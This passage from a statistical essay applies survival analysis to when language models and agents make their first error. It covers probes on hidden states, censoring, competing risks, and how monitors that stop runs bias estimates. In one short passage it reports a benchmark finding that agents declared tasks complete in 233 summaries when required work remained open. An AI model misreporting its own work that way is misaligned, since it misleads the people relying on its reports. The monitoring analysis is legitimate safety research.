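The output statistics must also be as recent as the probe reading. For token 40, x can include log-probabilities only up to token 39, because the log-probability of token 40 is unknown until the model draws that token. But the model computes its whole distribution for token 40 from the state at token 39, before the draw. The entropy of that distribution, a measure of how widely the probability is spread, is therefore available at the same time as the probe reading from token 39. If an analyst includes that reading in the regression but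 omits the entropy, the probe has an unfair advantage because it uses information one token more recent than the output statistics do.

Medical researchers use lags for the same reason. *Personalized health coaching via coachable health age and counterfactual wearable trajectories* (2026) tests whether a health score computed from wearable devices predicts heart and metabolic disease. An undiagnosed illness could already be lowering the score in the period when a doctor finds it, so the study uses the score from the preceding 90-day window. Similarly, a language model's error may begin before the labelled step. A model might choose the wrong formula at step 8 and write its first false equation at step 10, so a reading from step 9 would come after the wrong choice. A lag of two or more steps lowers this risk but cannot remove it, because nobody knows how much earlier the error began.

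### Keeping the answer out of the predictors

If the hazard regression is fitted on the same runs used to train the probe, it would return a large β even if the hidden states held no information about errors, because the probe's readings would already contain the outcomes of those runs. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's hidden states contain 3,584 numbers, and a linear probe with that many weights and a constant can reproduce almost any pattern of labels on up to 3,585 examples, including labels assigned by coin toss. Yuan and colleagues trained their probe on 100 problems. Penalising large weights reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

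The analyst trains the probe on some tasks and fits the hazard model on others. When tasks are few, cross-fitting makes it possible to use all of them for both. The analyst divides the tasks into, say, five groups, trains a probe on four, takes readings on the fifth, and repeats this until every run has a reading from a probe that was not trained on its task. All runs on a task must stay in the same group, because otherwise the probe can use features that identify the task to predict the outcome from its training runs. The layer must also be chosen within the training groups, since picking the best of 28 layers on the evaluation runs would fit the probe to those runs. The five probes may produce readings on slightly different scales, so the analyst standardises each probe's readings with the mean and standard deviation from its own training tasks.

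The labels also affect what the probe learns. Subhnil and colleagues trained probes on whether the final answer was correct, on the success rates of rollouts, and on the position at which a run becomes unrecoverable. Final-answer labels do not record where a run went wrong, so a probe trained on them might give the same reading from the first step to the last. A more direct method is to replace z with the whole hidden state and fit the weights using the hazard likelihood. The probe is then trained on the event the model is meant to predict, at the chosen lag. The rule about separate tasks still applies.

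Some predictors reveal the outcome even though they involve no training. One is position as a fraction of the run's final length. If an agent stops soon after it makes a fatal mistake, the mistake always falls near 100% of the run, so this fraction will appear to be an almost perfect predictor in a regression. A monitor at step 40 cannot compute the fraction, because the run could last 42 steps or 400. *Last Step Matters* (2026) compares an agent's confidence at the final step with its average over the first 70% of the run. That comparison is legitimate for finished runs, but nobody can tell where the first 70% ends while the run is under way. The highest reading in the whole run, the run's average log-probability and its total token count also can't be known until the run ends, but a running average up to step t − k can be used.

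### Many rows, few tasks and fewer errors

A table with one row per step can make a study seem to have much more independent data than it does. In the identifier task of *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, 8,664 responses come from 1,508 prompts, and only 345 of these prompts produced any error. Runs on the same task share its difficulty, so ten failures on one hard problem carry much less information than failures on ten different problems. If a study has 50 tasks with 20 runs each, and outcomes within a task have a correlation of 0.3, its 1,000 runs give about as much information about the overall failure rate as 150 independent runs. Standard errors should therefore treat the task as the unit, either with a cluster-robust formula or by resampling whole tasks. Retraining the probe in every resample is better still, because the probe's weights are also estimates.

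Clustering corrects the estimated uncertainty but does not change the estimate of β. If hard tasks have both higher readings and higher hazards, β will be large even when the reading never changes before an error. Separating differences between tasks from changes within a generation requires a term for each task's unobserved difficulty, called frailty, which a later section covers.

At token level, errors are also rare. Five hundred first errors in a million token rows mean a hazard of 0.0005. The information in such a table depends much more on the number of errors than on the number of rows, and 500 errors support a few dozen coefficients at most. Serval's 19 errors would support one or two. To save computation, an analyst can keep all rows with an error and a random 1% of the others, which leaves about 10,500 rows. The odds in this sample are a hundred times too high, so the analyst adds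 ln(0.01), or −4.61, to the fitted constant. Under the logit link, the sampling does not bias β. A small penalty on the coefficients helps keep them finite when a predictor separates the few errors from the other rows. The health-score study, which had 906 diagnoses in 164,336 intervals, used such a penalty.

The other option is to use longer steps. Modeling one hazard per line of reasoning requires fewer rows and makes the labels less doubtful, but the probe reading may be a hundred tokens old when the error occurs.

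### Why the fitted model does not yield a survival curve

Survival analysis distinguishes external from internal covariates. An external covariate takes values that don't depend on the run, such as the length of the problem or a list of questions that the researcher wrote in advance. An internal covariate is one that the run produces, such as a probe reading. When generation stops, there are no more hidden states to read. If generation continues after an error, later readings are taken on a prefix that already contains an error.

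A probe reading is an internal covariate, so the fitted hazards do not multiply to a survival probability, as they would with an external covariate. The reading from the end of step 10 gives the hazard at step 11, but the probability of staying free of error through step 20 also depends on the readings from steps 11 to 19, which do not exist yet. Waiting for those readings does not help, because a reading from an error-free step 19 exists only if the run has survived through step 19.

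Assuming that the latest reading will persist can badly understate the risk of an error. Suppose a run's current reading implies a hazard of 0.01. If the reading stays the same, the run has a 90% chance of getting through the next ten steps without an error. But if after each step there is a 10% chance that the reading jumps by two standard deviations and stays there, raising the hazard to 0.048 as in the earlier example, that chance falls to 80%. The risk of an error doubles from 10% to 20%, even though both calculations use the same fitted hazard model and differ only in the forecast of the reading.

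The same issue affects the interpretation of process reward model scores. Zhang and colleagues describe log S(t) as the log-likelihood of eventually reaching a correct answer from the current state, but they define S(t) as the probability that no wrong state has occurred up to step t. These two probabilities are equal only at the last step.

Landmarking avoids the need to forecast the reading. The analyst picks a step, called the landmark, and keeps only the runs that are still free of error at that step. The analyst then uses the reading at the landmark to predict a first error within a fixed window, such as steps 21 to 30 for a landmark at step 20. Repeating this at steps such as 10, 20 and 30 shows whether the reading becomes more informative as runs proceed. The estimate averages over whatever the reading does inside the window, so the analyst doesn't need to model its path. However,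 the method ignores the readings between landmarks, and predictions from different landmarks may disagree. Runs that finish inside the window are competing events and are handled as described in the next section.

A joint model makes the forecast explicit. It has one part for how an underlying state moves from step to step and how the readings reflect it, and another for how the hazard depends on that state:

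z(t) = m(t) + noise,  logit h(t) = α(t) + β m(t − k).

*Deep State-Space Generative Model For Correlated Time-to-Event Predictions* (2024) uses a similar model for hospital patients. A hidden physiological state evolves over time, and the discrete-time hazard of each event is a function of the state at that step. For language models, *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) also uses a hidden state. It treats hallucination as a lasting condition of the reasoning that rarely starts or stops within a single step, and each step's score as a local and possibly noisy observation of that condition. Nobody appears to have added a hazard of the first error to such a model. A joint model uses every reading and can forecast, but it depends on its assumptions about how the readings change over time. If the readings jump and the model assumes they drift smoothly,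 its survival curve will be wrong.

With language models, there is a third option that medicine lacks, which is to generate rollouts from the prefix and take a probe reading at every step of each one. These readings are draws from the actual distribution of future readings. Averaging the survival product over the rollouts takes some care, because each path should follow the run only while it is free of error. If the rollouts are also labeled, the share that contain an error estimates the risk directly, and the researcher doesn't need a hazard model for that prefix. The approach is therefore most useful when text is easy to generate but takes a lot of work to check.

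### Noise in the reading

A probe reading is a fixed function of the prefix, so repeating the measurement gives the same number. The reading can still be a noisy indicator of whatever makes errors likely, because the probe's weights come from limited training data and the hidden state also reflects features such as punctuation and phrasing.

Noise in the probe reading pulls β towards zero. If the reading is the underlying quantity plus independent noise, the estimated coefficient is roughly the true one times the reading's reliability, which is the share of its variance that comes from the underlying quantity. This approximation works well when errors are rare and the model has no other predictors. With a true coefficient of 0.8 and a reliability of 0.7, the estimate is about 0.56. A two-unit increase then multiplies the estimated odds by 3.1 instead of 4.95.

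If output log-probabilities are correlated with the quantity the probe is meant to measure, γ picks up part of the effect that β loses, and the log-probabilities seem to matter more than they do. A weak probe can therefore make internal states seem to add nothing. Conversely, the probe reading can seem to matter more than it does when x is a poor summary of the output, such as the log-probability of a single token.

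Whether to correct β for noise in the probe reading depends on the purpose. A monitor will also use the noisy reading, so the uncorrected β is the right one for building it. A claim about what the hidden states contain needs a correction or a less noisy reading. The simplest way to reduce the noise is to average several readings. Averaging four readings with independent noise raises a reliability of 0.7 to 0.90, but readings from neighbouring tokens share much of their noise, so the real gain will be smaller. All four readings must come from before the step being predicted.

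Two-phase designs are another possibility. *Two-phase analysis and study design for survival models with error-prone exposures* covers studies in which researchers have an easily collected but error-prone measurement for everyone and collect the accurate one only for a chosen subset. For language models, the error-prone measurement could be the probe reading, which takes little compute, and the accurate one could be the success rate of many rollouts from the same prefix, which takes much more.

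### Survival models fitted to language models so far

Three studies have fitted regressions of this family to the behaviour of language models or agents, each with a different event.

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* fits the same logit model to one row per step, with step dummies as the baseline. Its agents play a version of the marshmallow test in which, at each of 20 steps, they can take one reward and end the episode or wait for two rewards at the end. Taking the early reward is the event, and runs that wait to the end are censored at step 20. Across 84,540 runs with eight models, telling the agent that it is a child rather than an adult multiplies the odds of taking the early reward at any step by 8.65. If the adult's hazard is 0.01, the child's is 0.08. Showing agents what their peers chose makes no detectable difference (odds ratio 0.99).

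All these predictors are fixed before the run starts, so the difficulties with internal covariates don't arise. The baseline is less convincing, because the pooled regression gives all eight models the same curve, shifted up or down, even though the study reports that some have a nearly flat hazard, others a spike at the start and others a second rise late on. Separate baselines for each model would fit better, and a sample of this size could support them. The study also reports that 17.6% of agents claimed, but its count of 14,025 is 16.6% of the runs.

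Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-to-Inconsistency*, study an event much closer to a first error. They put 700 questions to nine models, keep the conversations in which the first answer is correct, and then apply up to eight rounds of pressure, with messages such as "Are you sure?" or a claim to be an expert who disagrees. The event is the first answer that departs from the correct one. Their predictors are distances between numerical representations of the text, which measure how far the conversation moves. They fit Cox models, the standard regression for continuous time, in which predictors multiply the hazard, and accelerated failure time models, in which predictors stretch or shrink the time until the event. An abrupt change from one user message to the next is associated with a much higher hazard. For GPT-4o, each unit of distance multiplies the hazard by about 4.7. The effect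 varies over rounds, which violates the Cox model's assumption that it is constant. In a discrete-time model, one would let β vary with t.

The best accelerated failure time models correctly predict which of two conversations fails first 87.4% of the time, compared with 86.1% and 86.8% for the two Cox models. This may not be a reason to prefer them, because the Cox models use values from each round, while the accelerated failure time models use a single summary per conversation. Cumulative distance grows with every message, so a conversation that lasts eight rounds has more of it than one that fails in the second. If the summaries cover all rounds up to the failure, they contain information about how long the conversation lasted, and large cumulative distances will look protective, as Li and colleagues report. They also find a protective effect with their Cox models, which don't have this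 problem. But in the same study, conversations in the top quarter of cumulative distance fail early, at a median of 4.2 rounds, which is hard to reconcile with a protective effect. One accelerated failure time model has a prediction error of 0.000 for the last round, which suggests either leaked information or an outcome fixed by the way the data are coded.

The same doubt applies to Li and colleagues' monitor, which estimates the probability of a failure in the next two rounds. In a test on 140 conversations, it raised an alert before the failure in 76% of the 88 that failed, and a false alarm in 19% of the other 52. They also cluster their standard errors by conversation, although each question recurs across nine models.

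*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fits a Cox model to the time until an agent first has the correct answer, so the event is a success. The agents search the web while answering medical exam questions and sometimes find the benchmark itself. The model has three predictors, which switch on during the run when the search results point to a site that hosts the benchmark, when a page contains the question, and when a page contains the answer. Finding the answer multiplies the hazard of a correct prediction by 2.2 to 8.9, depending on the benchmark. The highest estimate comes from a benchmark with only five turns in which an agent found the answer, and its 95% interval runs from 2.5 to 32.

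These switches are internal covariates, since an agent can find a leaked page only while it is still searching. On five of the six benchmarks, search results that point to the benchmark go with a *lower* hazard of a correct answer. Probably this is not because the links do harm but because agents search longer and more widely on questions they cannot answer, so the switch is partly a sign of a hard question. A probe reading could also be misleading as a covariate if it partly reflects how hard the question is.

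None of the three models includes a probe reading, and a further search found no hazard model of first errors that does. *Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026) proposes a Cox model for agents, with predictors such as response time and how complete the reasoning is, but labels its survival curves a hypothesis.

Process reward models are the closest existing work. Gadetsky and colleagues, and Gan and colleagues, compute step probabilities from hidden states, but these states belong to a second model that reads the finished step. Zhang and colleagues also train a separate model. Forecasting would require hidden states from the model that writes the solution, with the reading for step t taken at the end of step t − 1 or earlier. The labels already exist for thousands of solutions. For any open-weight model whose exact output was saved, a single pass over the text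 reproduces the hidden states up to rounding.

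## How should runs with no observed error be handled?

An error-free run contributes one factor to the likelihood for each step it passed. This is correct only if the run stopped for a reason unrelated to the error that might have come next. If the stopped runs had a higher or lower risk than comparable runs that went on, the censoring is informative, and the estimated hazard will be wrong.

| Why the run stopped | How to treat it |
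|---|---|
| It reached a limit on tokens or turns | Right-censored, if the limit was the same for every run |
| It filled the context window | Right-censored, if the model accounts for the length of the prompt and of the text so far |
| It finished without an error | Competing event |
| A monitor or a person stopped it | Usually informative |
| The infrastructure crashed | Right-censored if the cause was outside the run, informative if the agent's own actions led to the crash |

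### Runs that only look free of error

These treatments apply to runs that someone has checked. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) examines 47 failed runs of a coding agent, 18 of which ended at the step cap. In every one, the agent had lost the task before it stopped, typically 28% of the way through. In a run of the median length, 75 steps, the 54 steps after that point don't belong in the risk set. The censoring point is therefore the last step that a reader or program found to be free of error, which may be long before the run ends.

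Agents can also reach the same step limit in different situations. In *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), agents use a geochemistry simulator to answer questions in at most 24 steps. Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models mostly failed by running out of steps after they had committed to an answer. If that answer was wrong, the error is already in the log, so the run isn't censored. Gemini Flash 3 reached the limit without a final answer on 117 of 200 questions, and those runs can be censored at step 24 if they contain no earlier error.

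Runs that stop too early are harder to classify, because whether a premature finish is itself an error depends on the definition. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents that act on behalf of patients. Of 1,053 incomplete runs, 744 ended because the agent declared itself finished with required work still open, and 219 reached the limit on actions. Of 717 closing summaries that clearly claimed completion, 233 came from runs that had not achieved everything required. These 233 summaries contain a false statement, so under a local definition the first error comes no later than the summary.

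### The cost of dropping error-free runs

Suppose 100 runs each have a hazard of 0.10 at every step and stop at the first error or after five steps. About 41 runs make an error and 59 don't. The 59 belong in the analysis even though they have no first-error position.

| Step | First errors | Risk set, all runs | Hazard, all runs | Risk set, failed runs only | Hazard, failed runs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
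| 1 | 10.0 | 100.0 | 0.10 | 41.0 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 9.0 | 90.0 | 0.10 | 31.0 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 8.1 | 81.0 | 0.10 | 22.0 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 7.3 | 72.9 | 0.10 | 13.9 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 6.6 | 65.6 | 0.10 | 6.6 | 1.00 |

All runs together have 41 errors in 410 steps at risk, which gives an estimated hazard of 0.10 per step. The failed runs alone have the same 41 errors in 114 steps, which gives 0.36. The hazard estimated from them also rises to 1 at the last step, although the true hazard is flat. Collections of failed agent runs, such as the 486 that Qi and colleagues annotated, therefore can't show whether agents become less reliable as a task goes on.

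The opposite mistake is to count every run that reaches the cap as an error there. This gives 100 errors in 410 steps, or 0.24 per step. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, use a similar shortcut when they score an agent's forecasts of its own success. If they have no estimate of a stopped run's chance of success, they set that chance to zero. They show that the best forecast under this score is the probability of succeeding before the limit, which is lower than the probability of succeeding eventually.

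*Estimation of Language Model Generation Length* (Nagpal, 2025) demonstrates both mistakes on real text, with the end of the response as the event. Nagpal took chatbot conversations of known length and treated them as if a 512-token window had cut them off. The true share of responses with at most 256 tokens was 49.1%. Dropping the truncated responses gave estimates of 60.1% on the dataset's training split and 65.3% on its test split, and treating them as complete gave 52.7% and 59.8%. The Kaplan–Meier estimator, which multiplies the shares that pass each step as in the formula for S(t), gave 48.0% and 46.6%.

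### Limits, full contexts and crashes

Runs that stop at a fixed limit are the easiest to handle. Raghu and colleagues state the usual condition that, for a given task, when a run stops must be independent of when its outcome would have been decided.

A cap that is the same for every run does not bias the hazard before the cap, even if it cuts off mostly bad runs. If every run may take 50 steps, the risk set at step 30 is complete whatever would have happened at step 60. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) finds that failed runs are longer than successful ones, by 12.6% to 82.5% depending on the agent and benchmark. If hard tasks have different limits from easy ones, the model needs a term for the task. According to *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of 9,374 runs by Mehtiyev and Assunção found that the link between length and failure reverses once task difficulty is taken into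 account.

A limit can also be fixed in one unit and informative in another. Whether a fixed compute budget is harmless, as Raghu and colleagues class it, therefore depends on the unit in which the hazard model measures time. Suppose every run may use 12,000 tokens and the model counts turns. Half of the runs go smoothly, using 200 tokens per turn with a hazard of 0.01 per turn. The other half run into difficulty, using 600 tokens per turn with a hazard of 0.05 per turn. The second group runs out of tokens after turn 20, so only smooth runs remain at turn 21, and the estimated hazard at that turn is 0.010 instead of the 0.022 it would be without the limit. Adding the average turn length so far as a covariate would remove this bias.

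Context windows have the same problem because the prompt, output and tool results share the space. In Nagpal's simulation, a 400-token prompt leaves only 112 tokens for the response. The Kaplan–Meier estimator assumes that the space left is unrelated to how long the response would have been without the limit. Its estimates fall slightly short of the true value, possibly because the two are related.

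Crashes are often not random. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes runs of one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, with different amounts of memory and processing power. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of runs under strict limits to 2.1% with three times the resources. The success rate did not change detectably between these two settings, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Treating the crashed runs as ordinary censored runs would therefore make the agent look more reliable than it was. In one task, some models began by installing a large set of Python packages and ran out of memory before writing any code. A study could reasonably count such a crash as an error because it follows from the agent's choice, whereas a crash caused by a failing server is ordinary right-censoring.

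Data that stop at the limit are not enough to estimate the average position of the first error, because some runs might have gone on for a long time without one. The restricted mean, which is the area under the survival curve up to the limit, needs no data beyond it. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* reports a restricted mean of 16.47 out of 20 steps for how long agents held out in its version of the marshmallow test.

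### Finishing is a competing event

A run that finishes without an error can no longer make one. Censoring it treats it as if it continued unobserved, with the same risk of error as the runs that are still going. *Statistical analysis of arthroplasty data* describes the medical equivalent. A patient who dies can't need a second hip operation, so censoring patients who die overestimates how many will need one.

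Let h_E(t) be the probability that an unfinished, error-free run makes its first error at step t, and h_F(t) the probability that it instead finishes there without an error. These are cause-specific hazards. The probability of still running without an error after step t is

G(t) = (1 − h_E(1) − h_F(1)) × … × (1 − h_E(t) − h_F(t)).

To make its first error at step s, a run must still be going after step s − 1 and then fail. Adding up these chances gives the cumulative incidence, the probability of a first error by step t:

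F_E(t) = G(0) h_E(1) + G(1) h_E(2) + … + G(t − 1) h_E(t), with G(0) = 1.

With an error hazard of 0.02 and a finishing hazard of 0.08, 10% of the remaining runs end at each step. A fifth of those end in an error, so 20% of all runs eventually err. The last column shows the error probability an analyst would read off a Kaplan–Meier curve after censoring the finished runs.

| Step | Still running | First error so far | Finished without error | One minus Kaplan–Meier |
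|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34.9% | 13.0% | 52.1% | 18.3% |
| 20 | 12.2% | 17.6% | 70.3% | 33.2% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 19.9% | 79.6% | 63.6% |
| 100 | 0.0% | 20.0% | 80.0% | 86.7% |

The last column tends to 100%. *Modelling competing risks in nephrology research* explains that researchers have read this quantity as the risk in an ideal world where the competing event doesn't exist, which here means that the model never finishes its answer. Even this reading assumes that the two events are independent, and *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* points out that the data cannot test this assumption. *A survival guide for drug survival studies in dermatology* mentions a rule of thumb that a competing-risks model is worth considering when the competing event is at least as common as the event of interest. A language model meets this condition if it completes more than half of its runs without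 an error.

The mistake does not affect the hazard estimate. Dividing first errors by the size of the risk set still gives 0.02 at every step, because finished runs leave the risk set either way. Only the conversion of hazards into a probability is wrong. For the same reason, the regression in the previous section needs little change. *Discrete-time Competing-Risks Regression with or without Penalization* (2023) notes that in discrete time the likelihood does not split into one part per event, since passing a step contributes 1 − h_E − h_F, which involves both hazards. It does split if the analyst first models whether the step contains an error, then whether an error-free step is the last. In the example, the second probability is 0.08/0.98 = 0.082, and (1 − 0.02) × (1 − 0.082) equals the 0.90 chance of continuing. The error regression then keeps its original form, and a second regression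 models whether an error-free step is the last.

*From Risk Sets to Martingales* (2022) stresses that the probability of ever making an error depends on both the error hazard and the finishing hazard. A probe can therefore seem to predict errors when it detects only how close the model is to finishing. For example, if two groups of runs have the same error hazard of 0.02 but finishing hazards of 0.08 and 0.03, 20% of runs err in the first group and 40% in the second. Such a probe would tell the groups apart, although the runs in both are equally likely to err at any given step. The Fine–Gray model, a common alternative, fits the cumulative incidence directly, so its coefficients would mix effects on the two hazards. It also keeps finished runs in its risk set, where they have no probe readings.

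A run with no observed error stays in the risk set until it ends, even if it has already reached the right answer. A coding agent may have a correct fix halfway through its run and keep editing, and *Termination Lag* (2026) cites work by Kim and colleagues showing that later edits can undo such a fix.

### CRATER

Jiang and colleagues have applied competing events to language models in most detail. Their model, CRATER (Competing Risks Analysis of Token Expenditure in Reasoning), has two events, a correct finish and an incorrect finish. A response still unfinished at 4,096 tokens is right-censored. For finish type k and language model m, the hazard at position s, the token count divided by 4,096, is

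h_k(s) = exp(x·β_k + log s + α_km(s)).

The vector x holds ten numbers that summarise the question's text. The function α_km consists of connected straight lines that can change slope at 18 positions, and a penalty discourages unnecessary changes. Jiang and colleagues treat tokens as continuous time, so an integral replaces the sum in the cumulative incidence.

They used 2,787 questions from MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, and collected ten responses to each from ten configurations of Qwen and Gemma models. Of these 278,700 responses, 3.42% reached the limit. They fitted CRATER on 1,400 questions and tested it on the other 1,387. Three of the ten configurations show how much the type of failure can vary:

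| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Unfinished | Correct among finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 77.9% | 21.9% | 0.2% | 78.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 88.2% | 2.1% | 9.7% | 97.7% |
| Gemma4 31B | 97.3% | 2.4% | 0.3% | 97.6% |

The last two models are equally accurate on the responses they finished. With unlimited tokens, Qwen3.5 9B might have answered between 88.2% and 97.9% of questions correctly, depending on how many of its unfinished responses would have been correct.

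In all ten configurations, the hazard of a correct finish rises early and then falls. In five of them, including both Qwen2.5 and both Qwen3 models, the hazard of an incorrect finish eventually exceeds it, so a response that ends late is more likely to be wrong than right. Letting the hazards vary with position improved the predictions only modestly. The prediction error, a mean squared difference averaged over all token limits, was 0.0910 for CRATER and 0.0939 with constant hazards. Keeping the varying hazards but leaving out the question raised the error to 0.0973.

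CRATER's average curves fit the data better than its separate curves for easy and hard questions. Correct answers to the easiest questions came earlier than predicted at first, and those to the hardest came later. Differences between questions that the ten numbers don't capture matter even more for repeated attempts. At a limit of 512 tokens, CRATER's single-attempt probabilities implied a 90.1% chance that at least one of ten attempts would succeed, but the observed rate was 51.4%. Adding a layer that corrected the average and let success rates vary between similar questions brought the prediction to 52.1%.

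For its headline result, CRATER routed each question to one of the ten configurations and chose one of eight token limits before generation began. Sending every question to Gemma4 31B with the full limit gave 97.30% correct answers. A version of CRATER that used the full numerical representation of the question, 4,096 numbers instead of ten, reached 96.42% at a 53.39% lower mean cost. Much of that saving doesn't require survival analysis. Averaging the results of similar training questions saved 43.95% with 96.41% correct, and a rule that ignored the question saved 20.38% with 96.42% correct.

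The prices are hypothetical and rise with the number of parameters a model uses per token. When Jiang and colleagues gave every model the same base price, the savings shrank to between 5.55% and 11.73%, and accuracy fell by more than the one percentage point they had allowed. Most of the routing choices kept the full token limit, so the test provides little evidence that predicting completion time caused the savings. They had also looked at the test questions in earlier experiments.

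CRATER treats finishes as events, rather than first errors. If a model makes a mistake, corrects it and ends with the right answer, CRATER records only the correct finish. It also predicts from the question alone, without output log-probabilities or hidden states. A first-error version would need the position of the first error in each response that has one, and would treat an error-free finish as the competing event.

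### Runs stopped because they look bad

Several recent systems monitor an agent and end runs that seem likely to fail. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) describes one, FailFast–RestartSmart, that restarts unpromising runs and cuts token use by 14.6% to 20.4% at a false-positive rate of 5%. Logs from such a system are missing the runs most likely to go wrong, or those most likely to succeed if the system stops runs on predicted success.

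Suppose 1,000 runs are free of error after step 10. A probe gives 200 of them a high reading, and their hazard at step 11 is 0.20. The other 800 have a hazard of 0.02. If all 1,000 runs continue, we expect 40 + 16 = 56 first errors at step 11, a hazard of 0.056. If a monitor instead stops a random 150 of the high-reading runs before step 11, we expect 10 errors from the remaining 50 and still 16 from the other 800, so the estimated hazard falls to 26/850 = 0.031.

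Inverse-probability weighting corrects this by letting each remaining run stand in for the similar runs that the monitor stopped. A high-reading run had a one-in-four chance of continuing, so it counts four times. The weighted estimate is (4 × 10 + 16)/(4 × 50 + 800) = 0.056, the correct value. Over several steps, the chances of continuing multiply. If c(s) is the probability that the monitor stops a run after step s, given everything it has seen up to then, the weight at step t is

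w(t) = 1 / [(1 − c(1)) × … × (1 − c(t − 1))].

When c is unknown, the analyst can estimate it with a second hazard model in which the event is the run being stopped. This works only if the model includes every factor that both influenced the decision to stop and predicts errors. An operator who stops a run because of something odd in the text may be using information that no recorded variable captures.

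A model that includes the probe reading does not need the weights if the monitor relied on that reading alone. Among the high-reading runs, 10 of 50 still fail, so their estimated hazard is the correct 0.20. But a comparison model with only log-probabilities would be distorted, because the stops depend on the probe reading, which it leaves out. Comparing the two models on unweighted logs would therefore favour the one with the probe.

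Most monitors stop every run above a threshold. A high-reading run then has no chance of continuing, so weighting the observed data cannot recover what would have happened. The monitoring must be designed to let a random share of flagged runs continue in a safe test environment. Exempting one flagged run in ten still stops most of them, but the resulting estimate is imprecise. Of 200 flagged runs, 20 would continue and about 4 would fail. Each failure counts ten times, so the estimate is about 40 errors, with a standard error of about 18. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) also controls censoring by design. Its event is the first unsafe response when a model answers the same prompt repeatedly, and the researchers choose how many responses each prompt gets within a fixed total.

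*EarlyEval* (2026) stops a benchmark run once it can predict the outcome with confidence, and records the prediction as the score. This saves computation, but a hazard model should not treat these predictions as observed outcomes. If it did, a probe that responds to the same features as the predictor would look accurate even where both are wrong. The analyst should instead censor these runs at the point where they stopped and apply the weights.

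### When nobody recorded the reason

Older logs often show only that a run ended. Weighting is then impossible, but the analyst can still calculate how much the missing outcomes could matter. For example, 100 runs of a task that always lasts 20 steps, with a hazard of 0.02 per step, might include about 30 that make an error, 50 that reach the end without one, and 20 that stop after step 10 for an unknown reason. The probability of an error is then between about 30%, if none of those 20 would have made one, and 50%, if all of them would have.

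These bounds are certain but wide. A study can narrow them by assuming that the stopped runs would have had some multiple of the usual hazard. About 4 of the 20 would have made an error at the usual hazard, which gives 33%, and 9 would have at three times that hazard, which gives 39%. The log provides no evidence for one multiple over another, so a study should report the result for a range of multiples.

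The same exercise works for the coefficient β of a probe. In the least favourable case for the probe, only the stopped runs with low readings were about to make an error. If β stays clearly positive after the analyst adds errors to those runs, the unexplained stops cannot account for the positive estimate.

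## Do AI agents fail at a constant rate?

The claim that AI agents fail at a constant rate rests on METR data that record only whether the agent succeeded in each run, not where the first error occurred. Researchers therefore can't calculate the hazard directly by dividing first errors by the size of the risk set. Instead, they infer it from how quickly success rates fall as tasks get longer.

### What METR measures

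In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as identifying which of four file names is a shell script. One of the longest, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes about eight hours. The researchers timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded, or a researcher's estimate if there were no usable times. Each agent attempted each task about eight times, and every run counted as a success or a failure. An agent that makes a mistake and repairs it before the end still succeeds, so the event being measured is the failure of the whole task, not the first error.

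Kwa and colleagues fit a separate curve for each agent. If a task takes a person t minutes, the modelled chance of success is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

At t = h the chance of success is one half, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The curve is logistic in log time, and statisticians call it log-logistic. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the horizon of the best agents had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) has since stressed that the horizon measures how long a task takes humans, not how long an agent can work on its own.

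The 80% horizon is the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time. It comes from the same curve and equals h × (1/4)^(1/β). Kwa and colleagues found it to be four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, which corresponds to slopes β between about 0.8 and 1. They do not report horizons for success rates of 95% or more because measuring those would require a very large set of tasks with almost no scoring mistakes.

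### Ord's half-life

Ord asked what it means for an agent to manage an eight-hour task but not a 16-hour one, when a 16-hour task is just one eight-hour task after another. His answer is that a long task is a chain of subtasks and the agent has to succeed at all of them. If every minute of human work carries the same independent chance of failure, the success rate halves with each additional h minutes:

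S(t) = 2^(−t/h).

If an agent fails at a constant rate and has a 50% chance of completing one day's work, it has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Its chance of completing an hour's work depends only on the total time, so it is the same whether the hour is divided into six parts or sixty. The 50% horizon is a half-life, like that of a radioactive atom, because the agent's past progress does not affect its chance of failing in the next minute.

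If an agent fails at a constant rate, its 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.322 times its 50% horizon. METR's 50% horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model, was 59 minutes, so the 80% horizon should have been 19 minutes. METR estimated 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, and Ord considered the difference to be within the margin of error. He also drew exponential curves over METR's success rates for six agents. Judging by eye, he found that they fit about as well as METR's curves overall, better for some agents and worse for others. He preferred the exponential because it is the simplest survival curve and has one parameter instead of two.

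Ord's check on the 80% horizon has limited independence because METR reads that horizon off its fitted curve instead of measuring it separately. Ord was therefore comparing one curve with another. If the 80% horizon is exactly a quarter of the 50% horizon, the fitted curve has a slope of 1, as Zhao notes. A log-logistic curve with that slope has a hazard of 1/(h + t) per human-minute, where h is the 50% horizon and t is the time into the task. If h is 60 minutes, the hazard falls from 1.7% per minute at the start to 0.8% after one hour and 0.4% after three. So the hazard halves by the 50% horizon, even though Ord found the curve very close to one with a constant hazard.

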